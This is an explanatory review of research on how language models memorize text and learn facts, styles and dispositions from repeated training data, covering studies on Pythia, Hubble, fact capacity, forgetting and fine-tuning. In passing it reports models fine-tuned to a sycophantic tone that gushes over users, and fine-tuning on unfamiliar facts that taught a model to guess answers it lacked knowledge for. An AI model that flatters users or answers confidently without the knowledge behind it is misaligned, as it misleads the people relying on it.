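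Models sometimes recite a passage that appears to occur only once in their training data. Huang and colleagues argue that this is usually an illusion. They first looked at passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite, and found that 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They then read the remaining 6%:

- 54% were templates, in which the prompt usually supplied the parts that varied;
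- 21% were variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording;
- 17% followed a pattern, such as a number sequence;
- 8% combined common phrases in a way that the prompt made clear.

Some of these passages had near-copies that an exact search could not find. Others were so predictable that the model could produce them without having been trained on them.

Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures by inserting a new passage into one batch (the texts behind a single parameter update) and continuing training. With 128 texts in the batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of the passage, and it reproduced less as the batch grew. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so memorizing an arbitrary passage from one exposure was very unlikely in models of this size. When the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens, the models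 reproduced only about five.

A single exposure can still have some effect. In the *Hubble* models trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on three of the planted test sets rose after training on one copy of each question. Choosing or producing a short answer requires memorizing much less than reciting a page does.

#### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sort memorized text by how the model probably came to produce it. They examined sequences for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, generated the next 32 exactly. They class a sequence as recitation if it has at least six duplicates in the corpus, and as reconstruction if it simply repeats itself or counts upwards, since a model could complete such a sequence without having seen it. They class all other memorized sequences as recollection.

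Prashanth and colleagues chose a threshold of six duplicates because predictability made the most difference there, not because memorization suddenly begins at that point. Among sequences with few duplicates, those that were easy for the model to predict were much more likely to be memorized, but this difference almost vanished for sequences with very many. They found that a threshold of six worked at least as well as other small numbers for predicting memorization.

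Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Much of the recollected prose was legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had learned slightly different versions of common texts, such as several translations of the same verse. If so, some of these sequences are like the variants that Huang and colleagues found, and the duplicate counts for these sequences are too low. The growth in recollection could still mean that larger models memorize rarer text, but this explanation weakens the evidence for it.

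#### Near-copies

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports planting ten near-copies of a passage, each with four tokens replaced, then measuring how well the model had memorized the original. The score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The ten near-copies therefore had nearly the same effect as ten exact copies, though this doesn't give the exact value of a single near-copy. A count of exact matches would miss nearly all of the near-copies.

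This also limits deduplication. When versions of a passage differ in a few evenly spaced words, no two share a long stretch of identical text, so software that searches for such stretches may keep every version. The model can still assemble the passage from their overlapping pieces.

### Does the kind of text, or the way of training, change the curve?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, argue that frequency and repetition matter less for memorization than redundancy, meaning how predictable the parts of a text are from one another. They divided about 10,000 sequences by whether Pythia models had memorized them. The average memorization score of the memorized sequences rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions increased from 0 to 60.

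That is weak evidence against an effect of repetition. The researchers chose sequences for the memorized group because they had high scores, so those scores had little room to rise. If repetition works by moving sequences from the unmemorized group into the memorized one, a comparison within each group would mostly miss the effect.

They also describe more redundant text as easier to memorize, which is hard to reconcile with their report that about 79% of the memorized sequences had low redundancy. The shuffling experiment by Huang and colleagues is better evidence that the kind of text matters, because it changed the order of the tokens but kept the tokens and the number of exposures the same.

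The training method can also change the curve. Standard training presents text from left to right. Fill-in-the-middle training, which developers use to teach models to complete gaps in code or prose, shows the model the text on both sides of a gap before it predicts the missing text. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with each method, on about 103 billion tokens. Both corpora contained book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times.

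Each model was given 100 tokens from an excerpt, and a success meant that its probability of producing the next 32 tokens exactly was at least 0.1%. Out of about 337,000 stretches of text, the model with standard training succeeded on 3,279 and the model with fill-in-the-middle training on 2,230. With standard training, each further repetition added fewer successes than the one before, much as Carlini and colleagues had found. With fill-in-the-middle training, successes rose roughly linearly with repetitions, starting below the standard model's but slightly exceeding them at 128 repetitions.

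Von Arx and Dieudonné attribute this to how each method presents a repeated excerpt. Standard training shows the same left-to-right sequence each time, whereas their fill-in-the-middle training put the gap in a different place each time. The fill-in-the-middle model was therefore trained on more varied versions of the excerpt, but had less training in reciting it from the beginning. So the logarithmic curve describes recitation under one common training method, and may not hold for other kinds of learning from repeated text.

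### What repeated text teaches besides its wording

A model that can recite a biography can't necessarily use the facts in it. *Hubble* tested this by training additional models on paraphrased biographies, with different wording for each copy. Each model was then given the original biography with one detail removed and had to pick the missing detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies got 100% right, compared with 89% for the one trained on paraphrases. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, and so was less like the training text, the model trained on paraphrases did better if training had included many copies of each biography.

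That advantage depended on the model and the test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details when given only a name. Models of both sizes also did no better than chance on questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, after training on reworded versions of those questions. Counting every paraphrase as a full copy could therefore overstate or understate its effect, depending on what the model has to do.

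The chat logs come closer to testing dispositions. Crowdworkers wrote them while playing characters from short descriptions, and *Hubble* gave one speaker in each chat a random username. One speaker, FloodBassoon371, talks about dancing and complains about country music. The models were trained on up to 256 copies of a chat but never on the character descriptions. Given a username and ten descriptions, they chose the right description about as often as chance. The best model did better when given a description and ten usernames, choosing the right username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, where guessing would give 10%.

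So a model can memorize what someone said and still do poorly at matching that person to a general description of their character. But these characters are defined mostly by hobbies and personal details, and the test measures whether the model can identify a speaker rather than behave like one. A model might pick up a speaker's manner without being able to match it to a description.

The invented biographies give clearer evidence about style. They all followed one template, giving a person's nationality, birthplace, university and so on in the same order. Models trained with planted text predicted even the biographies with zero copies in their training data better than models trained without planted text did. They had learned the template, and probably some links between nationalities, birthplaces and universities, from biographies of other people. The relevant count for learning the template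 is therefore the number of biographies that follow it, which can all be about different people, rather than the number of copies of any one biography.

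## Experiments with invented facts and controlled exposure

Researchers can only estimate how many training documents mention a real fact. They avoid this problem by inventing people and events, as the Hubble team did for its biographies. An invented person can't appear in earlier training data, so researchers can set the exact number of exposures in advance.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch only on biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program picks these details at random (except the place of work, which follows from the employer) and turns them into six sentences. It chooses one of 50 templates for each sentence and shuffles the sentences, so a person can appear 1,000 times, almost certainly with different wording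 each time.

They measured in bits how much the models learned. One bit is the information needed to identify one of two equally likely options, and identifying one of *M* such options takes log₂(*M*) bits. A birth city drawn from a list of 200 takes about 7.6 bits, and a person's details together take 47.6. Partial knowledge also counts, so a model that narrows the 200 cities down to 50 equally likely ones has learned 2 bits.

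After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of these people.

These figures are for models filled to capacity. A model with spare capacity can learn nearly all of its facts from 100 exposures each, so a fact doesn't need 1,000. The number of exposures limits how many facts a model of a given size can store, and a tenfold cut in exposures only halves that number.

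#### Why later estimates differ

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. They too trained models from scratch, but on real, obscure facts, mostly from a commercial database of companies. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts that a model could recall with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with model size. It also rose with more passes over the data, levelling off after about 1,000. From a similar experiment, they estimated that storing the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact, but converting this figure into bits would require knowing how hard each fact is to guess.

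With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorize almost nothing to the 95% standard. That standard doesn't count partial knowledge, and a model that had narrowed every answer down to two options would fail it, so the result doesn't establish a minimum number of exposures for learning.

The highest estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on sequences of random tokens and measured how many fewer bits it took to encode a sequence with the model than without it. Every token in a random sequence counts towards the total, whereas only the name and details count in a biography, even though the model also has to learn the surrounding sentences and connect each detail to the right person. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter,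 but neither study tested it.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained models on facts that were not written as sentences. The models saw only a subject and a relation, such as "Paris" and "capital of", and had to produce the object. The facts used in the experiment were random, every name was a single token, and a model succeeded only if it recalled the whole set without error. Even with up to 40,000 exposures and much more careful tuning of the training settings, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on sets of 1,560 facts or more.

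Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with a model's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. This is compatible with a capacity of 2 bits per parameter because width doesn't account for the size of the table that holds one such list for every name. In the largest test, with 49,920 facts, the table made up 99% of the parameters and the rest of the model had 4,617. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, but the agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that 1,000 exposures had brought their models close to the limit.

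### Gaining and forgetting

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learn invented facts, one training step at a time. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, resumed pretraining on the original corpus and inserted 120 invented passages, including one about the government of Mars. In one version of the experiment, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, ten paraphrases appeared, and in a third, the passage appeared once.

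At each step, they measured the log-probability that the model gave to a key phrase from the passage in three contexts: its original sentence, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a new sentence that drew on several parts of the passage. The log-probability jumped after each exposure, most for the original sentence and least for the new one, then fell until the next exposure. It rose over the ten exposures because part of each gain remained at the next exposure.

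A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the part that survives. Suppose each exposure adds *g* to the log-probability of a fact, and a fraction *r* of everything gained so far survives until the next exposure. Just after exposure *n*, the total gain is

Lₙ = g + r × Lₙ₋₁ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

which settles at g/(1 − r) as the exposures continue.

| Exposures | Total gain if r = 0.9 | Total gain if r = 0.1 |
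|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00g | 1.00g |
| 2 | 1.90g | 1.10g |
| 5 | 4.10g | 1.11g |
| 10 | 6.51g | 1.11g |
| 50 | 9.95g | 1.11g |
| No limit | 10g | 1.11g |

If the model needs a gain of 5g before it answers correctly, seven exposures are enough when *r* is 0.9, but no number is enough when *r* is 0.1. Less of each gain survives a longer gap between exposures, so a fact could appear thousands of times in a very large corpus without the model learning it. This would also explain why Hubble's planted texts had less effect on the model when the corpus was larger and the copies were further apart.

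Chang and colleagues found that real forgetting slows down over time instead of removing a fixed fraction per interval. About as much is lost between 100 and 200 steps after the last exposure as between 200 and 400. The first exposure also adds more than later ones do. They extended the forgetting curve to estimate when a gain would disappear completely, and they suggest that a model can never learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than some such limit, which they call the learnability threshold. This is a hypothesis, because it extrapolates from ten exposures at a single spacing, and they warn that the true threshold may differ from the estimate and vary between facts.

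Training conditions affect both how much a model gains from each exposure and how quickly it forgets. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had more effect, but they estimated that the model would forget completely dozens of times sooner. Models from later in pretraining gained no more per exposure than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that later models could recite longer stretches of a new passage, so the stage of training may matter more for exact recitation than for the gains Chang and colleagues measured.

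Dispositions might behave differently under the same mechanism. Suppose a habit appears in some form so often that 99.9% of the gain survives from one document to the next, and each document adds only a hundredth of *g*. The total settles at 0.01*g*/0.001 = 10*g*, the same as for the well-spaced fact, but removing any one document would barely change it. This result requires different documents to reinforce the same habit, which experiments on separate facts can't show.

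### Exposures that produce no recall

Other training text can compete for the model's capacity as well as cause forgetting, the only effect included in the calculation above. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by making seven-eighths of the training text biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom came up less than once on average. Each person in the remaining eighth still came up 100 times, but the models stored about 20 times less about those people than models trained without the extra text.

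When the extra text instead repeatedly described just 1,000 people, it did no harm. Putting a special token at the start of every biography in the useful eighth cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a website's name at the top of a page. The effect of 100 exposures can therefore vary tenfold depending on whether the text marks which documents are worth learning from.

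#### A critical share

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharper effect when they mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up between 10% and 45% of the text. At 25% or below, the model recalled almost nothing. Accuracy rose steadily only once the share passed 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and 80% when they made up 40%.

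They then trained the smaller model for 16 times as long at a share of 20%, which exposed it to each biography about 3,000 times. Recall stayed near zero, even though this was three times the number of exposures that filled Allen-Zhu and Li's models to capacity. The model also had room for all 320,000 biographies, if they carry about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's and the model stored nothing else.

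Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack, where the best use of limited space is whatever has the most value for its size. Suppose a little extra capacity would reduce the loss on biographies by *b*, or the loss on web text by *w*. If biographies make up a share *s* of the training text, storing more of them reduces the overall loss further only when

s × b > (1 − s) × w.

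Below that share, a model that minimises its overall loss uses the capacity for web text, however long training lasts. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so *w* is smaller and the critical share is lower. As predicted, the critical share fell with model size, following a power law for both the invented biographies and real knowledge taken from Wikipedia.

The theory also predicts that randomly removing some of the biographies can increase the number that the model memorizes, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. The remaining biographies fill the same share of the training text, so each one appears more often and the model gains more by using capacity to memorize it.

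Forgetting may explain part of the effect, alongside competition for capacity. With a fixed set of biographies, a lower share also means a longer gap between appearances of the same person, and the theory describes a fully trained model that doesn't forget. The experiments on the share therefore can't separate the two causes. The shares tested are also far larger than those in a real corpus, where all of Wikipedia may be less than 0.1% of the text. The exact thresholds are specific to the small models and biographies used.

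Real facts also differ in frequency, so they would cross a threshold at different points, and an average over thousands of them could still follow the smooth curve that Kandpal and colleagues found. A disposition that appears in many documents might have a single threshold of its own. Another of Gu and colleagues' experiments gives slight evidence for this. The model had to learn to calculate the slope between two points from examples with random coordinates. This is a skill rather than a stored fact, and it showed the same sudden change.

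#### A long plateau

Early exposures can also fail to produce recall because the model has not yet developed a way to look facts up. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on similar biographies and tested them with wordings they had not seen for that person. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Their loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level achievable from these statistics alone. They started to learn individual people's details only after this plateau.

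The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Everyone appeared equally often, so the models needed a roughly constant number of exposures per person before recall began.

During the plateau, the early exposures taught the models a way of retrieving facts that worked for every person. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier tokens affect a prediction, and the models came to attend more to the person's name when predicting a detail. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

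This makes the count for a single person an incomplete measure. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people much more common than others, the plateau became shorter because the model could develop the retrieval mechanism on the common ones, but it then learned about the rare people more slowly. The best results came from changing the mix during training, which kept the plateau short and still gave the model enough exposures to the rare people later.

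### Varied documents and terse lists

Invented facts also let researchers change the wording while keeping the number of exposures the same. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the freshly worded biographies with one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times. Models trained on the fixed text stored slightly fewer bits per parameter, but they were much worse at using what they had stored to answer questions. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, models trained on varied text could answer most questions about the other half. The same researchers had found in earlier work that models trained on fixed text could complete the biographies but answer almost none of these questions.

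Chang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at each exposure, even when the test sentence was a paraphrase, but the model also tended to forget them faster. By step 2,000 the gains were about equal. For the model from the latest stage of pretraining, the rate of forgetting on paraphrased test sentences was the same whether it had trained on identical copies or paraphrases. Ten exposures may be too few for the problem with fixed wording to develop, and completing a sentence is closer to the training text than answering a question.

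Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared more realistic kinds of text. For each invented event in *FictionalQA*, they had GPT-4o write a structured list of people, places and other details, then turn it into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer without seeing the documents.

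They divided the material in several ways:

- by event, with every document about a third of the events left out of training;
- by document, with one document in each style left out for every event;
- by style, with all the news articles, for example, left out;
- by event again, but training on the lists instead of the documents.

Llama and Gemma base models were trained further on batches in which 5% of the samples were invented documents and the rest were web text. When invented documents made up 50% or 100% of the samples, the models seemed only to memorize them word for word.

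Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose most with the document and style splits. It rose less with the event split, which left out some of the relevant events, and least with the lists, even though the model had memorized them almost perfectly. The lists are most fairly compared with the event split, because both cover the same two-thirds of the events. The event split's full documents raised accuracy more, although the lists stated the details more directly.

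The lists and documents also differed in ways other than variety. Training included only about 66 lists, so filling 5% of each batch meant repeating them much more often than the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. The questions also came from the full documents, so some of the answers may never have appeared in the lists. Still, the result shows that heavy repetition of a small, uniform set of texts can produce near-perfect memorization and little usable knowledge.

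Rewording a fact can make it easier for a model to use, but reversing it seems to give the model something new to learn. Lu and colleagues trained models to name a company's legal representative and also to name the company from the representative. Learning both directions took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts.

In the *FictionalQA* experiments, accuracy also rose on questions about events the model had never trained on, almost as much as on questions about events it had trained on. Training on web text alone did not produce this improvement. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that the invented documents overlap more than intended, or that the model learned what such documents usually contain.

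That makes the experiment weaker evidence about facts, but closer to what one would expect of a disposition, which has to carry over to situations the training text never described. A model trained on fixed wording can fail to use even a simple fact in a new setting, so anyone counting flattering documents would also need to record how many different situations they cover.

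## Fine-tuning experiments that compare styles with facts

Researchers can compare styles with facts directly by fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained model on a style and another on a set of facts. Recent experiments suggest that much of the apparent difference in how easily models learn the two comes from comparing one style with hundreds of facts. For several years before that, researchers usually concluded that a model picks up a style from a few hundred or a few thousand examples but hardly learns new facts at all. If that were right, and if dispositions resemble styles, the number of training documents might matter much less for a disposition than for a fact.

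### Where the usual view comes from

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompts with good answers. Three-quarters came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the answers uniform. Human judges compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial models. The judges rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, in 65%.

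Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

Very small additions to the training set seemed to matter. The 1,000 examples included no conversations with several turns, and adding 30 of them greatly improved the model's dialogue. Another 13 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Refusing is closer to a disposition than a format, so this result weakly suggests that some dispositions need few examples, although the model might have answered many of those prompts safely without the 13 examples.

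A preference test is also a poor measure of knowledge, since judges may like a fluent answer without checking it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, and crowdworkers judged about 70% of the resulting answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's own. The table shows how three features of style changed with the amount of training text. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

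| Feature | Before fine-tuning | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |

Styles also differ in how much training they need. The model had fully learned the authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, but its use of lists came close to ChatGPT's only after more than seven times as much text. A model can use that tone in every answer, but it has to learn which prompts call for a list.

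Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Gudibande and colleagues took this as evidence that imitation copies style but not knowledge. Part of the fall may be due to format, since the test required an exact match and a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. When they instead trained the same two models on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs resembling the test, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%, not far from ChatGPT's 31%. The pairs covered different questions from the test, so the models had probably become better at giving short factual answers from knowledge they already had.

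*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) also provides evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. It compares fine-tuning on the LIMA examples with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The task examples led to much higher scores on those tasks, so a small training set can improve task performance as well as conversational format.

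### New facts, and the habit of guessing

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked which facts the model knew beforehand, which none of these studies did. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of a fixed size, varying the proportion of unknown facts.

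The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. By 50 passes it had learned every example in the set, so fine-tuning can teach new facts if it continues for long enough. But this came at a price, which Gekhman and colleagues summarised with a linear fit:

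test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

in percentage points. *K* is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the training set, and *U* is the same fraction for unknown examples. Each new fact learned did about as much harm as each familiar one did good. In the worst case, with only unknown facts in the training set, accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

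The model could also get worse at kinds of question that were absent from training. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming who founded an organisation, a mild example of narrow fine-tuning with broad effects. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on facts had taught the model a disposition to give answers without having the knowledge to support them.

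This makes it hard to count the documents behind a disposition. Every training example was a correct answer, and its text had nothing to do with guessing. An example gave the model practice in guessing only if the model did not already know the fact. Someone who had the documents but not the model could not tell which ones encouraged guessing.

When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model declined about 41% of the test questions and answered 61.8% of the rest correctly. More training no longer reduced that accuracy.

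How often a fact appears in pretraining seems to affect this habit too. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) found that fine-tuning on little-known facts makes a model less accurate even if pretraining included those facts. On three question sets, models fine-tuned on the better-known half of the facts beat those fine-tuned on the other half by 4 to 7 points.

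They attribute this to a shortcut. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model can ignore the name and answer "actor" because that is a common occupation. Fine-tuning on a fact that the model has stored only weakly strengthens this shortcut, which can then override facts that the model has stored. In their small simulation, the difference between popular and unpopular facts shrank as pretraining continued and the model saw every fact more often.

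### Ten tones and 259 articles

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) taught both a style and a set of facts to the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

For the style experiment, the researchers started with 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot about everyday subjects such as food and films. A language model rewrote the chatbot's replies in ten tones: formal, informal, humorous, optimistic, pessimistic, disinterested, sarcastic, melancholic, condescending and sycophantic. For each tone, the researchers trained three copies of Gemini, each for 40 passes over roughly 500 to 700 exchanges. They then gave the same new prompt to one model trained on each tone and asked another language model to match the ten replies to the ten tones.

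The evaluator matched 96.3% of the replies to the right tone, and got all ten right in 94.7% of sets. Random matching would get one in ten right on average, although Zhao and colleagues put this at 30%. The two scores imply that when the evaluator made any mistake in a set, it got only about three of the ten right. If it had just swapped two similar tones, it would have got eight right. The errors therefore came from a few sets that went badly wrong, and the tones were nearly always distinct.

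For the facts, Zhao and colleagues used 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training data ended. They again trained for 40 passes over the text. Their test questions covered three to five facts from each article, such as the heat index recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024. The models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

Sycophancy was one of the tones, but the experiment provides little evidence about sycophancy as a disposition, because the evaluator only had to recognise a sycophantic manner in small talk. In one rewrite, for example, the chatbot gushes over a user who likes pineapple on pizza. Nobody tested whether the model would also agree with a user's false claim, such as that Dante came from Rome.

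The two experiments also differed greatly in document frequency. Hundreds of exchanges showed each tone, while each fact probably appeared in one article. If so, the model had 20,000 to 28,000 exposures to each tone and about 40 to each fact. The gap between 96.3% and 11% might therefore appear even if styles and facts depended on exposures in the same way.

### Varying one thing at a time

Zhao and colleagues then tried to find out which differences mattered. They trained nearly 700 models on 350 datasets and gave each model six kinds of test, which produced about 4,000 results. The facts were invented and came in pairs that could not both be true. In one pair, a football referee had shown either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. Every fact had about 10,000 characters of text. A model could answer nearly all the test questions when it had the facts in its prompt.

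Accuracy fell substantially, roughly as a power law, as the number of facts rose from 20 to 200 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text and the number of passes also grew. The exact shape of this decline is uncertain because the larger settings had only one run each.

The type of information mattered too. Models learned numbers less well than categories, such as which fossil occurs near which other fossil. They learned emotional facts, such as how a baker feels when her dough rises, at least as easily as categories. Their wrong numerical answers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but were not close. For example, one model gave 912 donors when the answer was 578.

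The subject of a fact made no clear difference to how well models learned it. They learned facts about a persona they were meant to play, such as a park ranger called Leif, about as well as facts about real or fictional things, even though fine-tuning is supposed to be good at changing how a model behaves. This is the most relevant comparison for dispositions, but the persona facts were mostly biographical or job details. The training text for personas was also always role-play, so the result may not hold for other formats.

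The format of the training text had a strong effect. Question-and-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning problems. Wikipedia-style articles gave low accuracy on all the tests, and models trained on them were worse even at completing articles than models trained on question-and-answer pairs. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the training task had a similar effect. Models trained on text containing the same facts retained 20% of them after learning to convert the text into the JSON data format, and 48% after more effective tasks.

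Models generally did best when the test resembled the training text. They did poorly on problems that required using a fact as one step in a longer argument, even when they could state it directly.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that styles and facts differ only in degree. They support this partly with a conceptual argument made in small steps. Teaching a model to write British English is close to teaching it to write as if it were British. That is close to teaching it to act like an athlete competing for England at a World Cup, then to act as if England had won, and then to believe that England won. No step is clearly the one where the lesson changes from a style to a fact. The steps show that the categories blur, but not that each step is equally easy to learn, so the conclusion depends on the grid of experiments.

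### How many bits is a tone?

Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone takes about 5 bits to specify, enough to pick one style out of 32. If a fact takes 10 bits, enough to pick one answer out of 1,024, then 200 facts take 2,000 bits, or 400 times as much as a tone. The Wikipedia test covered roughly 800 to 1,300 facts, or 8,000 to 13,000 bits at 10 bits each, and the articles contained many other facts.

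A lack of storage space can't explain the poor result, because at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, even 13,000 bits would fit in 6,500 parameters. The difference is in how much training each bit received:

| | One tone | 20 facts as question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Information to learn | 5 bits | 200 bits |
| Training text | 200,000 characters | 200,000 characters |
| Text per bit | 40,000 characters | 1,000 characters |
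| Examples per tone or fact | 500 to 700 | about 39 |
| Passes over the text | 40 | 100 |

A tone contains as much information as half a fact, so even the smallest runs in the grid required the model to learn 40 times as much information as a tone, from the same amount of text. Yet these runs gave the highest accuracies in the grid when the training and test both used questions and answers. Most of the gap between 11% and 96.3% therefore seems to disappear when the facts are few and the training format matches the test.

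The figures don't show that it disappears completely. Zhao and colleagues say some test questions may have closely resembled training questions, which would inflate the scores for that format. No run in the grid taught a tone, so the comparison is between different tests with different scoring. Numbers also remained harder than categories when the quantity and format were the same, which Zhao and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain.

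Part of the answer may be that the experiments equalised the number of facts but not the number of bits. Specifying a three-digit number takes almost 10 bits, while specifying whether a baker is satisfied or exhilarated takes about one if those are the only options. A model that has learned only the approximate size of a number has learned some of those bits but still scores zero.

If the difference is one of degree, the number of examples needed to teach a disposition should depend on how much there is to specify. A model should need fewer examples to learn "agree with the user" than "agree about matters of taste, correct factual errors, and be gentler with children", because the second has several conditions and the model would need examples of each. The imitation models were slower to learn when to use a list, which fits this pattern.

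### Storing a fact and being able to retrieve it

Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that some of the wrong answers behind the 11% score may have been failures to recall facts the model had stored. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated storage from recall by training small models in two stages.

Jang and colleagues got most of their results from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, using invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy of the model on 1,000 pairs written only as statements of the form "The capital of A is B", and another copy on the same pairs written in five forms, including a question and an instruction. In the second stage, they trained both copies on identical text, in which 1,000 new pairs appeared only as statements, about eleven times each. They then tested 300 of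 the new pairs with several prompts.

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first of these prompts appeared in either stage of training. Both copies had clearly learned the new capitals, and their results differed because of what they had learned before being trained on them. After four times as much second-stage training on the statements, the first copy still scored zero on the prompt that begins with a dash.

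The ability to retrieve a fact from a new prompt depended little on which facts the first stage used. Average accuracy on the second and third prompts still reached 68% when the first stage paired other countries with the wrong capitals, and 94% when it used currencies. In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues wrote just 1% of the new pairs in the five forms and kept the others as statements. Accuracy on the others rose from 2.4% to 50.8% for the prompt "The capital of X:", but not every prompt benefited, as the last row of the table shows.

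Jang and colleagues also took the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at a given layer, from immediately before the answer in a prompt that worked and copied it into one that failed. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. A state from a prompt about another country, or about a currency, worked almost as well. The capitals must therefore have been in the model already, but it lacked a general way of reaching them from the failing prompt. Zucchet and colleagues saw models develop a similar retrieval mechanism during their plateau, and it also worked for every person in the data.

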